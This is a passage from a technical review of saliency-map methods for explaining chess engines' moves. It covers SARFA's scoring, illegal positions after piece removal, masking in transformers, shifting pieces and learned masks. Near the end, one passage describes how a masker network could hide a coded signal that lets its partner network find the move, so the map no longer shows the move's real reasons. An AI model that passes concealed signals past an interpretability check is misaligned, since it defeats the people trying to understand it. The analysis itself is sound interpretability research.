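With numbers that large, the specificity term is usually close to either 0 or 1. If a removal lowers the chosen move from 300 to 120, the move is still the best by 20 centipawns, so its share stays almost exactly 1 and the score is 0. If the move falls to 80 instead, its share is practically zero and the score is 1. With evaluations in pawns, the same two removals score 0.561 and 0.652.

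Using centipawns also changes the relevance term. If the main alternative improves from 100 to 400, the term does not reduce the score at all, because that move already held all the probability in the second distribution. The irrelevant pawn then gets the maximum score of 1. If the third move rises from 50 to 400 instead, the KL divergence is 50 and the score is only 0.038. The pawn's score therefore depends heavily on which rejected move improves, even though the two started only 50 centipawns apart.

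Expected scores between 0 and 1 cause the opposite problem, because the softmax becomes almost flat. If one of thirty moves wins and the other 29 lose, the winning move's share is only 0.086. A piece whose removal turns that win into a loss scores 0.10, although the move depends on it completely. Rescaling the map would make the piece visible, and the scores separate the pieces well in this case, since a piece whose removal only makes one other move winning scores 0.009. But K is 0.97 for that second piece, so nearly all of the difference between the two scores comes from specificity.

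An implementer can set the scale by dividing all the Q-values by a constant, usually called a temperature, before taking the softmax. Converting centipawns to pawns is the same as using a temperature of 100. No temperature is obviously correct, so anyone comparing SARFA maps needs to know which one each map used. The implementer also has to choose a Q-value for each forced mate, because an engine reports it as a number of moves. Spinnato's method needs no temperature because it has no softmax over moves.

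### Negative changes and missing moves

Δp is negative when removing a piece raises the chosen move's share. For example, removing a white piece that supports the main alternative weakens that alternative, so the chosen move stands out more. Puri and colleagues describe the score as lying between 0 and 1 but give no rule for negative Δp.

Putting a negative Δp into the formula can produce a meaningless score. Suppose the chosen move has a share of 0.50, its main rival 0.45 and a third move 0.05, and removing a piece reduces the rival's share to zero. The chosen move's share rises to 0.909, so Δp is −0.409. In the distribution over the other moves, the third move's share rises from a tenth to 1, so the KL divergence is ln 10 and K is 0.303. The harmonic mean is then +2.33, more than twice the supposed maximum, even though the removed piece supported a different move. When Δp equals −K, the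 formula divides by zero.

The simplest fix is to set the score to 0 whenever Δp is negative. This keeps the map readable but hides the pieces that favour another move. A second colour could show them, much as the signed score of Iyer and colleagues identifies objects that lower the program's expected reward.

Δp is undefined for the piece that makes the chosen move, because removing that piece makes the move illegal and leaves it without a Q-value in the altered position. An implementer could treat the move's share as zero, which would usually give the piece a high score, or leave the piece unscored and colour it separately. Either way, the colour reflects a convention rather than a measurement. Δp is also undefined when removing a piece exposes the mover's own king to a check that the chosen move does not deal with. The same is true when the chosen move is a pawn capture and the removed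 piece is the one it would capture, because a pawn moves diagonally only to capture.

Because the score counts only moves that are legal in both positions, it ignores any new move that removing a piece makes possible, however strong. It also leaves the removed piece's own moves out of the calculation for the original position. If one of those moves was a strong alternative, the chosen move's original share rises. In the worked example, leaving out the second move raises that share from 0.821 to 0.924. The original share used for comparison therefore differs slightly from piece to piece.

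Huber and colleagues misstate the SARFA formula in their appendix, where they define K as the KL divergence itself instead of 1 / (1 + KL). This reverses the relevance term, so in the worked example the knight would score 0 and the irrelevant pawn 0.435. If their code follows the appendix, their SARFA results are for a different score.

### A queen sacrifice on h7

One chess example in Puri and colleagues is a queen sacrifice. White's queen captures on h7, next to Black's king, and the king has to take the queen. White's rook then gives mate on h5. The king cannot escape to g6, which White's bishop guards. The SARFA map highlights the queen, the rook and the bishop.

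The rook gets its score because without it there is no mate, and Qxh7 loses the queen. White's other moves also get worse without the rook, but by much less, so the share of Qxh7 falls sharply. Removing the bishop has a similar effect, because the king can then escape to g6 and White has again given up the queen for very little. SARFA thus picks out the bishop even though it neither moves nor gives check during the combination and only covers g6.

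The queen is highlighted for a different reason. Removing it makes Qxh7 impossible, so its score can only come from the implementation's rule for missing moves. The queen would be highlighted in the same way if the engine had chosen any other queen move, so the reader learns nothing new from the colour.

By the same logic, more than the three pieces in the paper's explanation should matter. On h7, the king is next to g7 and g8 as well as g6, so something has to block or guard those squares too. If a black piece stands on g7, for instance, removing it would give the king a way out and make Qxh7 a blunder. That piece would deserve a high score even though it belongs to Black and never moves.

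The map also doesn't show the order of events: that the rook moves after the queen, or that the bishop matters only once the king has reached h7. A student who already suspects a sacrifice could work out the rest from the three highlighted pieces, but the map leaves out the forced capture that connects them. *PVCFA*, a follow-up project by mrcMlnr, tries to address this by removing pieces along a whole line of moves, so that the map shows their part in the full sequence.

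### Which engines the maps explain

Puri and colleagues wrote that they wanted to understand how AlphaZero chooses its moves, but most of their chess maps explain Stockfish 10. Unlike AlphaZero, Stockfish 10 had no neural network and judged positions with a formula its developers had written and tuned. Stockfish didn't add a network until 2020.

SARFA works with either type of program because it needs only Q-values. But good maps from Stockfish 10 are weak evidence that a network will give sensible Q-values when a piece is removed. Stockfish 10 did not learn its evaluation from typical positions, as a network does, and it searched each altered position before returning a Q-value.

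An appendix includes chess maps for a program called "LeelaZero", but the link leads to the repository of Leela Zero, which plays Go. The maps probably come from Leela Chess Zero. The appendix gives no network version or search settings, so a reader cannot tell whether the maps explain a network's first estimate or the result of a search.

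## Removals that produce illegal chess positions

Removing some pieces leaves an illegal position, so the engine cannot return a valid evaluation. These are often the pieces a tactic depends on.

### When a removal is illegal

A position is illegal if the side to move could capture the enemy king, because a player may not end a move with their own king under attack. For example, if it is White's move, Black's king cannot be under attack.

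The original position meets this condition, so a removal can break it only by creating a new attack on Black's king. Pawns, knights and kings attack the same squares whatever else is on the board, so deleting another piece never gives them a new target. Rooks, bishops and queens attack along lines, and any piece in the way blocks them. Deleting one piece opens such a line only if no other piece was blocking it. With White to move, a removal is therefore illegal in exactly two cases:

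- The piece is a king.
- The piece was the only one between Black's king and a white rook, bishop or queen that attacks along that line.

The colour of the blocking piece makes no difference. On the first board below, it is White's turn and the blocker is White's own bishop on e4.

```
8  . . . . k . . .
7  . . . . . . . .
6  . . . . . . . .
5  . . . . . . . .
4  . . . . B . . .
3  . . . . . . . .
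2  . . . . . . . .
1  . . . . R . K .
   a b c d e f g h
```

All 13 of the bishop's moves leave the e-file and give discovered check from the rook. If the analyst deletes the bishop instead, the rook attacks Black's king on White's turn, which makes the position illegal.

In the next board, the blocker is a black knight on e5, again with White to move.

```
8  . . . . k . . .
7  . . . . . . . .
6  . . . . . . . .
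5  . . . . n . . .
4  . . . . . . . .
3  . . . . . . . .
2  . . . . . . . .
1  . . . . R . K .
   a b c d e f g h
```

The rook pins the knight to the king and can capture it at once. Deleting the knight exposes the king in the same way.

Stockfish's source code already computes these pieces. It stores them in a set named `blockersForKing`, which the program needs for testing whether a pinned piece may move and whether a move gives discovered check. There is one such set for each king, and the side to move determines which of them makes a removal illegal. With White to move, the four possibilities are:

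| Only piece between | Its colour | Its role | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| White attacker and Black's king | Black | Pinned | Illegal |
| White attacker and Black's king | White | Can give discovered check | Illegal |
| Black attacker and White's king | White | Pinned | Legal, White is in check |
| Black attacker and White's king | Black | Can give discovered check | Legal, White is in check |

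If it were Black's turn, the legal and illegal rows would swap.

Programmers also use a stricter definition, under which a position is legal only if legal moves can lead to it from the starting position. In the forum thread *Position Causes Stockfish and Komodo To Crash* (2020), Sesse and syzygy discuss how hard it would be to write a program that tests for this. syzygy doubts that any chess interface would reject a position where two pawns give check at once, although no legal move can produce that position.

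### Why the gaps fall in bad places

Suppose the first board also has a black queen on b7. White captures it with the bishop, and Black cannot recapture because the bishop's move uncovers a check from the rook. Any explanation of the move has to include the bishop, since it both makes the capture and opens the line, but the bishop is also the only piece besides the kings that the analyst cannot remove without making the position illegal.

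This happens in real positions too. In *The REAL value of chess pieces*, the developer of the `/piecevalue` command examines the most important moment of a puzzle, when a white bishop stands on h7 next to Black's king on h8. White wins by exchanging rooks and then moving the bishop to e4 with discovered check, which wins Black's queen. The developer calls the bishop's value "nonsensical" because the position without it is invalid. A pawn beside the bishop has a meaningful negative value, since White is ahead by about 10 pawns but the game would be a draw if that pawn were removed.

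A piece can also lose its score partway through a tactic. In one example from Puri and colleagues, White's rook captures on d6 and Black's rook recaptures. White's bishop then pins that rook to Black's king, and White can attack it again by advancing the pawn on e4. The SARFA map of the starting position highlights the e4 pawn. But by the time White is ready to advance it, the black rook is the only piece between the bishop and the king, so a new map would have no score for the rook, which is the target of White's plan.

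### Legal removals that leave the mover in check

Deleting the mover's own pinned piece is legal, but it can remove most of the moves the analyst wants to compare. In this position, it is White's turn and White has no castling rights. The lowercase *r* is Black's rook.

```
8  . . . . r . . .
7  . . . . . . k .
6  . . . . . . . .
5  . . . . . . . .
4  . . . . . . . .
3  . . . . N . . .
2  . . . . . . . .
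1  R . . . K . . .
   a b c d e f g h
```

White has 15 legal moves, ten with the rook and five with the king. The knight has none, because Black's rook pins it. Removing the knight puts White in check and leaves only four legal moves, all by the king. If the engine chose a rook move, that move has no Q-value in the altered position.

An ordinary piece value still works here, because the engine can evaluate a legal position where White is in check. SARFA works less well, because it drops the ten rook moves from both positions. If the chosen move was one of the four remaining king moves, its share now depends on only three other moves. If the chosen move is the only one left, its share is 1 both before and after the removal, so the specificity term is 0 and the piece scores 0 however important it is.

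Deleting a black piece that was shielding White's king from a black rook has the same effect. That piece may be the reason for White's move if White is moving the king to avoid a discovered check.

### Castling rights, en passant and history

Engines usually read a position as FEN, a one-line text format. The first board above is `4k3/8/8/8/4B3/8/8/4R1K1 w - - 0 1`. The first field, up to the first space, lists the pieces from the eighth rank down to the first, with digits for empty squares. The `w` means White is to move. The remaining fields hold castling rights, a possible en passant square, a counter for the fifty-move draw rule, and the move number. Deleting a piece's letter from the first field doesn't change the other fields.

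Castling rights left over after a rook is removed cause the most trouble. In a copy of Stockfish's code from before March 2026, the program looks for the castling rook by starting in the corner and moving one square at a time until it finds a rook of the right colour. Suppose White may castle only on the kingside and the analyst removes the rook on h1. If White's other rook is on a1, with no other white rook between them, the search stops at a1 and White gains a right to castle queenside that it did not have in the game.

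If there is no rook to find, the search for one runs off the edge of the board. In the user report *I'm experiencing Stockfish 16.1 failing to respond*, Black had only a king and eight pawns, but the FEN still gave Black both castling rights, and Stockfish stopped responding. The reply advised deleting those rights from the FEN.

When a pawn advances two squares, an enemy pawn beside it may capture it *en passant* on the next move, as if it had advanced only one. FEN records the square the pawn skipped. If the analyst deletes that pawn, the record points to a capture that no longer exists. Stockfish ignores an en passant square if no enemy pawn is in front of it or no pawn is in place to capture. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260204-1656* (2026) lists a stricter check that keeps the square only if an en passant capture is legal.

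If the network also reads earlier positions, the analyst could delete the piece from those boards too, so that it doesn't suddenly vanish. But this can create new contradictions. For example, if the piece captured a bishop two moves ago, the bishop now disappears with nothing to capture it. An analyst who instead omits the history should also omit it for the original position. Otherwise the score mixes the effect of removing the piece with the effect of omitting the history.

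python-chess, a programming library for working with chess positions, has separate error codes for a missing king, bad castling rights, an invalid en passant square and an enemy king in check. The distinction is useful because these errors need different repairs. A leftover castling right can simply be deleted without touching the pieces or the turn, but an exposed king has no such repair.

### What an engine does with an illegal position

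Stefan Meyer-Kahlen, who created UCI, the standard protocol for communicating with chess engines, made the interface responsible for preventing illegal positions. His explanation, which appears in an exchange between Sesse and syzygy, was that this keeps engines simple. According to Stockfish's documentation, the program may crash on an illegal position. In piece removal, the analyst's script takes the place of the interface, so the script must check that each position is legal.

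The engine may also return a normal-looking score before it crashes. *Win by Segfault and other notes on Exploiting Chess Engines (Draft)* (2020) describes a board with White to move and a white bishop on f7 already checking Black's king. Stockfish searched to depth 11 and reported an advantage of 8.73 pawns, with a main line that began by moving the bishop off f7, and then crashed. Its code for testing moves forbids capturing a friendly piece but not the enemy king, so the search may have reached a board with only one king. A script that saved the last score before the crash would have recorded +8.73 as if it were valid.

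According to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260318-1949* (2026), Stockfish now exits when it receives invalid FEN or a position it classes as unsupported. Sobczyk, who made the change, defined unsupported positions by what the engine can handle correctly, not by the rules of chess, so a position that Stockfish accepts may still be illegal.

### Skipping the piece

Puri and colleagues leave a piece on the board if removing it would make the position illegal. This keeps invalid evaluations out of the map, but the skipped piece is left uncoloured, just like a piece with a score of zero. In the position with the black queen on b7, the bishop that wins the queen would have no colour.

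A separate marking would solve this. The legality test already identifies the blocking piece, the attacker behind it and the king in front of it, so the program could draw the line connecting them. A student might find that line more useful than a score for the bishop.

### Changing the side to move

When the engine considers an altered position illegal, Spinnato gives the move to the other side. On the boards above, Black would then be in check from the rook and have to respond, which is legal. But the subtraction becomes

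score = E(P, White to move) − E(P without x, Black to move)

so two things have changed at once. To isolate the piece, the analyst would need the evaluation without x and with White to move, and no such evaluation exists.

Whose turn it is can by itself decide a game. Suppose White has a king on e5 and a pawn on e4, and Black has a king on e7. If it is Black's turn, White wins because Black's king has to move and let White's king advance. If it is White's turn, the game is a draw. Giving Black the turn can therefore raise White's result by half a point in some positions and lower it by half a point in others. After an illegal removal, Black has to use the extra turn to answer the check, so the usual advantage of having the move may be small or absent.

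For a pinned piece, changing the turn has roughly the same effect as letting White capture it. In the knight example, capturing on e5 leaves Black to move, in check, without a knight. Deleting the knight and changing the turn gives the same position, except that White's rook is still on e1. White wins both before and after the deletion, so the knight scores about 0. That is reasonable for a piece that Black is about to lose, but the score does not show that the pin is the reason.

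Spinnato's method can still help a reader find a pin. In one of his examples, White's bishop pins Black's queen, and White's queen is also pinned. The map ranks the black queen as the worst piece and the white bishop as the second best, which Spinnato suggests could lead a novice to notice the pin. The ranking is only a clue, because a low score can have many other causes. SARFA would have skipped the black queen with White to move, since a pinned queen must be pinned to its king, the only more valuable piece.

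Changing the turn can also create an illegal position. If the side to move is in check, giving the turn to the opponent lets the opponent capture the king. jshriver, another contributor to the crash thread, wanted evaluations from both sides for every position in a large collection of games. He removed the side to move from each record, tested both options, and found a position that crashed the engines.

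The game history also becomes inconsistent. Black made the move that led to the original position, so if Black moves again, the record shows two black moves in a row. This matters only for networks that take earlier boards as input.

### Assigning a draw

If the position is still invalid after the change of turn, Spinnato gives it an expected score of 0.5, the value of a draw. The position remains invalid when both kings are under attack, because then it can't legally be either side's turn. A single removal can cause this if the piece was blocking a white attacker on one line and a black attacker on another, or if White is already in check and the removal exposes Black's king.

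Leftover castling rights could also trigger the default. Spinnato keeps the original castling rights in the altered positions, so a position can have castling rights but no rook to castle with. A program that rejects such positions would do so whichever side is to move, and they would all count as draws.

Spinnato intends the default of 0.5 to keep bias small, and it does in level positions, where the original evaluation is close to 0.5. But if White's expected score is 0.95, any piece whose removal triggers the default scores 0.95 − 0.5, or +0.45, whether it is a queen or a pawn and whichever side owns it. A black pawn would then appear to help White almost as much as a decisive extra piece. If White's expected score were 0.05, the same pawn would score −0.45.

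Spinnato's published scores average over many combinations of pieces, which reduces the error. Suppose a black pawn normally lowers White's expected score by 0.02, but in a quarter of the combinations the position without the pawn gets the default of 0.5, while the position with it scores 0.95 for White. The average is 0.75 × (−0.02) + 0.25 × 0.45, or about +0.10, so the black pawn appears to help White. Spinnato does not report how often his program used the default.

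The table compares the remedies on two of the boards above, counting a White win as 1 and a loss as 0. White wins both original positions. In the first, after the removal and change of turn, Black has a queen against a rook and normally wins.

| Remedy | White bishop on e4, with a black queen on b7 | Black knight on e5 |
|---|---|---|
| Skip the piece | No score | No score |
| Change the turn | About +1 | About 0 |
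| Assign 0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |

Spinnato would change whose turn it is on both boards, because that makes the positions legal. The last row shows the result if a program used the default without first trying this change.

### Evaluating the position anyway

A network without a search never reaches a king capture, so it returns a number even for an illegal position. For example, Stockfish gave Black's h4 pawn +1.17 in Sobczyk's sample.

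An engine's evaluation of a position with a king open to capture might still be a fair estimate of the material and the open lines, but nothing can confirm it. An analyst who doubts the evaluation of an unusual but legal position can run a longer search, whereas this kind of position has no legal continuation to search. Such positions also never occur in games, so a network trained only on games has seen no examples of them.

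### The king has no score

Every method that deletes pieces leaves the kings without scores. Spinnato gives the example of a game between Denis Khismatullin and Pavel Eljanov at the European championship in Jerusalem. White's best move is 44.Kg1, a quiet king move, but the map cannot give the king any importance. It highlights Black's passed pawn on d3, because without that pawn White can give mate in several of the altered positions. A student using the map would get no hint that the best move is a king move.

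The gap is widest in endgames, where few other pieces remain. In the ending with kings on e5 and e7, the pawn on e4 is the only piece that can have a score. Without it the game is a draw, so the pawn scores +0.5 on Black's turn and 0 on White's. The difference comes entirely from which king has to move aside.

*Explaining a chess agents moves using local interpretable model agnostic explanations*, a thesis that tests its method on 102 chess puzzles, estimates the king's importance by moving it to another square instead of deleting it.

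## Masking squares, shifting pieces and learned masks

Researchers who study image classifiers usually cover part of a picture instead of deleting an object from it. The chess equivalent would be to hide a square from the network and see whether it still chooses the same move. This would avoid some illegal positions, because hiding the king's square doesn't remove the king. It would also give empty squares a score. But most chess networks have no way to represent a hidden square.

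### Why covering a square usually empties it

An AlphaZero-style network encodes an empty square as all zeros, so masking an occupied square with zeros removes the piece, and the resulting position may likewise be illegal. Masking an empty square leaves the input unchanged, so the output stays the same and the square always scores 0.

A larger mask removes several pieces at once. Suppose Black has castled, with a king on g8, a rook on f8, a knight on f6 and pawns on f7, g7 and h7. A three-by-three mask centred on g7 deletes all six pieces, including the king.

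Intermediate values don't help either. Grey is an ordinary colour in a photograph, but a value of 0.5 in a pawn plane would mean half a pawn, which no training position contains.

Koller, Fürnkranz and Bertram (2026), in *RePAIR*, use a thirteenth plane that marks empty squares. Thirteen zeros for a square would then mean neither a piece nor an empty square, so an analyst could use them to mark the square as hidden, but the network would still need training on this code. Koller and colleagues instead added the plane so that their network could output a probability for each possible content of a square. During training, they hid whole positions from a game, never single squares.

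Feng, Veeriah and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles*, trained models to fill in boards where a mask token replaced some of the contents. Empty squares have their own token, so a hidden square and an empty one are different inputs. *Conditional Generation of Creative Chess Puzzles with Diffusion Models* (2026) uses the same approach with a 268-million-parameter network. These networks compose puzzles rather than choose moves, so they can't produce a saliency map by themselves.

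An analyst could use such a model to predict what might stand on the hidden square, then have an engine evaluate the position with each prediction filled in. The square's score would be the original evaluation minus the average of these evaluations. The analyst would have to sample the predictions at random in proportion to their probability. As Feng and colleagues point out, the most likely prediction is often an empty square, so always using the top prediction would often amount to removing the piece.

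This score could differ greatly from a piece value. In scholar's mate, where Black's h7 pawn is worth −7.1, a model that had learned from real games would nearly always put the pawn back. If it did so 99 times in 100 and otherwise left the square empty, the score would be about −0.07.

### Hiding a square inside a transformer

Leela's newer networks are transformers that give each square its own token, and hiding a token hides more than the piece on that square. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a version in which each token is a list of 112 numbers. Of these, 96 cover the square's current and past contents, and the rest hold castling and en passant information, a move counter and a record of repetitions.

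Setting the first twelve numbers to zero empties the square in the current position but leaves the piece in the history. Setting all 96 to zero marks the square as empty in all eight positions. Setting all 112 to zero also erases the castling information from this token, although the other 63 tokens still carry it. Even then, the first layer's input for that square isn't blank, because the network first adds a learned list of numbers for the square.

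The analyst could instead block the token's information from reaching the other squares. Transformers pass information between tokens through *attention*, in which each token takes a weighted mixture of the others. The Leela network in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) has 15 layers with 24 attention heads each, so the analyst would have to block the square in all 360 heads.

In Monroe and colleagues' network, blocking attention to a square wouldn't hide it completely. The network compresses the whole board into a short summary and uses it to adjust the attention between every pair of squares. A piece on the blocked square contributes to that summary, so it can still influence the result.

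Hiding a square also affects the output. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* explains that Leela scores each move using only the final numbers at the squares where the move starts and ends. Without a token for h7, the network could not score a queen sacrifice there. If the analyst keeps the token but stops its information from reaching the other tokens, the network can still score the move, but it was never trained with tokens blocked this way. A bad move might then mean that the piece was important, or only that the blocking disrupted the network's calculations.

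Recent studies of Leela change the network's internal numbers rather than hiding its input. In *activation patching*, researchers run the network on the original position and on an altered one, then copy the internal numbers for one square at one layer from one run into the other. If this changes the chosen move, the information at that square and layer matters to the choice. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) applies this technique to a version of Leela that receives only the current board, so the history does not have to be altered too. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), Lin, Jin and colleagues replaced parts of Leela with components that are easier to interpret, then intervened on those components.

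Activation patching helps show where the network uses information about a piece. But it still needs an altered position, and the researcher has to choose one that is legal and relevant.

In *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models*, Razlighi, Mahdavi Amiri and colleagues (2026) trained image and video generators to mark the best move on a picture of the board. They compared piece removal with attention, which can be mapped without changing the input. In puzzles where the player could win an enemy piece, removing that piece lowered the strength of the image model's mark by 0.67, compared with 0.05 for another enemy piece. The model's attention to the piece that could be won was also slightly higher, but this was already true before the model had learned any chess, so the attention did not reveal that the mark depended on that piece.

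### Adding pieces to test empty squares

An empty square can be essential to a move. Puri and colleagues recognised that SARFA can't show this because it only removes pieces, and they suggested adding pieces in future work. The back-rank mate shows how adding pieces could work. Here White is to move, and the rook mates on e8.

```
8  . . . . . . k .
7  . . . . . p p p
6  . . . . . . . .
5  . . . . . . . .
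4  . . . . . . . .
3  . . . . . . . .
2  . . . . . . . .
1  . . . . R . K .
   a b c d e f g h
```

Removing pieces can't reveal that squares e2 to e7 must be empty for the rook to reach e8, or that f8 must be empty for its check to reach the king.

Suppose the analyst adds a black pawn to each empty square in turn. Pawns can't stand on the first or eighth rank, which leaves 45 squares to test. The mate fails when the pawn is on e2, e3, e4, e5, e6 or e7, because the pawn blocks the rook's path to e8. The mate doesn't depend on f2 or h2 being empty, but it also fails when the pawn is on either of those squares, because the pawn checks White's king and Re8 doesn't get the king out of check.

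Repeating the test with a white pawn removes those two false results. A white pawn on any square from e2 to e6 still blocks the rook, which confirms that the line must be open whichever side the pawn belongs to. A white pawn on e7 also blocks the rook, but it can promote to a queen on e8 and give mate itself, so the evaluation would hardly change even though the chosen move has become impossible.

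Pawns cannot test f8 because they cannot stand on the last rank. A black knight could stand on f8 and block the check, but a black knight on d6 would also prevent the mate by guarding e8, so a map made with knights would highlight d6 as well. Adding one piece at a time, using every type except the king in both colours on every empty square where it may stand, would create 554 altered positions from this small one, some of them illegal. Removing each piece other than the kings creates only four.

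Razlighi and colleagues give an example where adding a piece changes the best move. In the original puzzle, White sacrifices a rook on h6 and forces mate in three moves. With a white bishop added on c3, White's queen can mate immediately on h8, because the bishop guards that square from a distance. Their model correctly switches to the queen move. When they removed pieces from the new position, the model's confidence depended most on the bishop and on Black's g6 pawn, which blocks the king's only escape.

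In this example, the rook sacrifice still works with the bishop on c3, but White has a better move. A large score for c3 would therefore not mean that the sacrifice needs the square to be empty. Before treating a score as evidence about an empty square, the analyst should check whether the added piece spoils the chosen move or makes a better one available.

### Shifting a piece

Moving a piece to a nearby square keeps the material the same, and it gives the kings a score. On the board above, some of the possible shifts have these effects:

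| Shift | Result of Re8 |
|---|---|
| Black king to h8 | Mate |
| Black king to f8 | The king captures the rook |
| White king to f1 | Mate |
| f7 pawn to f6 | The king escapes to f7 |
| f7 pawn to e7 | Impossible, because the pawn blocks the rook |

Black's king matters because one of its two possible shifts prevents the mate, while White's king does not matter because the rook still gives mate whichever neighbouring square that king is shifted to.

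The pawn shows the disadvantage of shifting. Moving it to f6 frees f7, the effect the analyst wants to test. Moving it to e7 also frees f7 but blocks the rook, so the result mixes the importance of the pawn's old square with that of its new one. The score therefore depends on which shifts the analyst tries and how they combine the results. Here, averaging would give Black's king half the maximum score, while taking the largest effect would give it the maximum.

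Shifting can also score pieces that can't be removed because they shield the enemy king. In the earlier position with a white rook on e1, a white bishop on e4 and Black's king on e8, deleting the bishop exposes the king illegally, but moving it to e5 keeps the line closed. If Black has a queen on b7, the bishop can no longer capture it from e5, so the score would show that the bishop matters. The new square has to be on the same line, because moving the bishop to d4 would expose the king just as deleting it does.

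The thesis *Explaining a chess agents moves using local interpretable model agnostic explanations* combines shifting and removing pieces in an adaptation of LIME, a general method for explaining a model's individual decisions. LIME makes many altered versions of an input and records the model's output for each. It then fits a simple formula, usually a weighted sum, to the results, giving more influence to the versions closest to the original. In chess, each piece could have its own weight in the sum, which would measure that piece's importance.

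On 102 chess puzzles, the adapted method performed about as well as the best existing techniques, so its advantage is that it can score kings. There is no sign that it is more accurate for other pieces. The weighted sum also has difficulty with pieces that matter only in combination. For example, in the back-rank position with the black knight on c7, the pawns matter to the mate only once the knight is gone, and a single weight per pawn cannot express this.

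For a king move, even shifting may not give a usable score. If the engine chooses Kg1 and the analyst shifts the king two files away, the king can't reach g1, so the move has no Q-value. The analyst can still compare evaluations, but this shows whether the king is well placed and doesn't explain why it should move.

To test whether their models respond correctly to altered positions, Razlighi and colleagues removed a piece other than a king or moved it to an empty neighbouring square, leaving the squares of the correct move unchanged. They then searched each new position to depth 18 with Stockfish 19 to determine whether the original move was still clearly best.

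The image model kept its original move 82.3% of the time when that move was still best. When another move had become clearly best, the model still kept its original move 35.3% of the time and found the new best move 39.5% of the time. A random legal move would have been right 5.1% of the time.

These figures show roughly how wrong a map can be because the network misjudges the altered position. If an analyst marked a piece as important whenever the image model changed its move, the map would miss about a third of the changes that matter and wrongly highlight about a sixth of those that don't. Much of this error probably comes from the model's general weakness, since it solves only 56% of the original puzzles, so a strong Leela network should do better.

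The image model normally refines its picture over 20 steps, with some randomness in the result. Reading the picture after a single step instead raised the share of moves it correctly kept from 82.3% to 94.7%, so many of the false alarms came from the randomness rather than the altered board. The share it wrongly kept hardly changed, at 35.9%.

### Following the expected line of play

*Some Chess-Specific Improvements for Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps* (Fritz and Fürnkranz, IEEE Conference on Games, 2021) proposes ways to adapt saliency maps to chess. Marco Molinari's 2023 thesis on *PVCFA* (mrcMlnr, GitHub) keeps piece removal but applies it along a line of expected moves.

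A sequence of maps could show when each piece becomes important, as in the queen sacrifice on h7. Before the sacrifice, a map has to summarise the bishop's part in the whole plan. After Black's king has captured the queen, removing the bishop shows directly that the king could escape to g6 without it there.

mrcMlnr claims that PVCFA carries "objectively" more information than SARFA because it shows how pieces take part in the whole action. The project includes maps for the puzzles that Puri and colleagues used. The thesis abstract, however, gives no measure of information and no test with players. A map can highlight more pieces and still be less useful, particularly if some of them have little to do with the move.

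The second claim is that PVCFA's exploration is mathematically faster. This is plausible because the method does not score every legal move after each removal. With thirty removable pieces and thirty legal moves, SARFA needs roughly 900 Q-values. PVCFA would need about 155 runs, or 31 for each position, if it evaluated only the positions along a line of five. These counts don't measure the quality of the maps.

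Following a line also adds a source of error, because the line may be wrong. Razlighi and colleagues found such errors in their video model, which draws its own move and then the opponent's reply. After a correct first move, it drew the opponent's best reply in 51.4% of puzzles. After a wrong first move, the figure fell to 28.6%, and the reply tended to make the mistake look successful. A map that follows such a line would show how the plan works if the opponent cooperates.

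### Training a network to hide what it doesn't need

Hammersborg and Strümke solve the problem of unfamiliar inputs by training a network with parts of the board hidden. They add a second network, the masker, which takes the full position as input and selects which parts the first network receives. They train the two networks together and use the masker's selections as the saliency map.

The masker gives a probability to each of the 768 inputs in the twelve piece planes. For each input, the program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and keeps the input if its probability is higher than that number. A knight with a probability of 0.8 is therefore visible in about 80% of the random masks. The program sets the hidden inputs to zero and passes the result to the playing network.

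Training balances two goals:

loss = prediction error + λ × (sum of the probabilities)

The first term rewards the playing network for predicting the right moves. The second penalizes showing information, and the constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. If λ is 0.01 and the masker lowers the probability of showing a piece from 0.9 to 0.1, the penalty falls by 0.008. Hiding the piece therefore improves the overall objective if it raises the prediction error by less than 0.008.

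The yes-or-no decision complicates training. Networks learn by calculating how a small change in each number would affect the error, but a small change in probability usually doesn't alter whether an input is visible. Hammersborg and Strümke therefore use a *straight-through estimator*, which makes a strict decision when the network runs but treats that decision as gradual when calculating how to improve the network. They report in the preprint that many of the combined networks were very unstable in training, probably because of this step. They got better results with a smaller masker and slower learning.

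Training a strong chess network from scratch would be expensive, so the playing network learns to copy an existing one. Hammersborg and Strümke ran the original network on positions from about two million high-level games and recorded its full policy for each position, which contains more information than the single move a human played. They cite an estimate that a network learning from human moves instead needs about 12 million games.

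The method's main advantage is its guarantee that the playing network can't see a piece if the masker always hides it. In one puzzle, the masker gave a very low probability to the bishop that should have made the winning move. The playing network apparently failed to find the move because nothing else on the board revealed that the bishop was there.

An ordinary piece value doesn't guarantee this, because a piece can score zero when two of its effects cancel. The learned mask is also fast to use, since the trained masker produces a whole map in one pass, without a separate run for each piece.

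### What a learned mask leaves out

Strictly, the guarantee applies only to inputs with a probability of zero. A piece with a probability of 0.1 looks unimportant on the map, but the playing network still receives it in one mask out of ten. The map also depends on λ, because a larger penalty on information makes the masker hide more pieces, which usually makes the predictions worse.

More importantly, the map explains the copy rather than the original network. The original was never trained with part of the board hidden, so it may rely on pieces that the copy has learned to ignore. For example, if the original finds the winning move in the failed bishop puzzle, a map that hides the bishop can't explain how. Hammersborg and Strümke don't report how often the copy chooses the same move as the original.

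A low score can also mean that a piece is easy to guess, as with the mated king on its usual square beside a rook. This follows from the training goal, because the masker's penalty is lower whenever the copy can predict a piece from its surroundings. The king's low score is the wrong result for a student, since the king is the target of the whole attack.

The masker's selection of what to show can also pass on information. Because the masker receives the entire board, it could in principle compute the best move and reveal a particular set of pieces as a signal. The copy would learn to decode the signal, and the map would highlight the signal instead of the reasons for the move. Hammersborg and Strümke acknowledge a problem of this kind, reporting that the networks seem to learn "somewhat adversarial representations" and that the method may obscure information rather than remove it. They suggest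 that ordinary networks probably have similarly strange representations, which the masker at least makes visible.

Empty squares are also a problem. The published maps colour an empty square according to the highest of its twelve probabilities. But an empty square's inputs are zero whether the masker hides them or not, so the copy can't tell an empty square from a hidden piece. The penalty pushes the masker to lower all twelve probabilities, and any remaining colour is not evidence that the square needs to be empty. Adding a piece to the square still tests this more directly.

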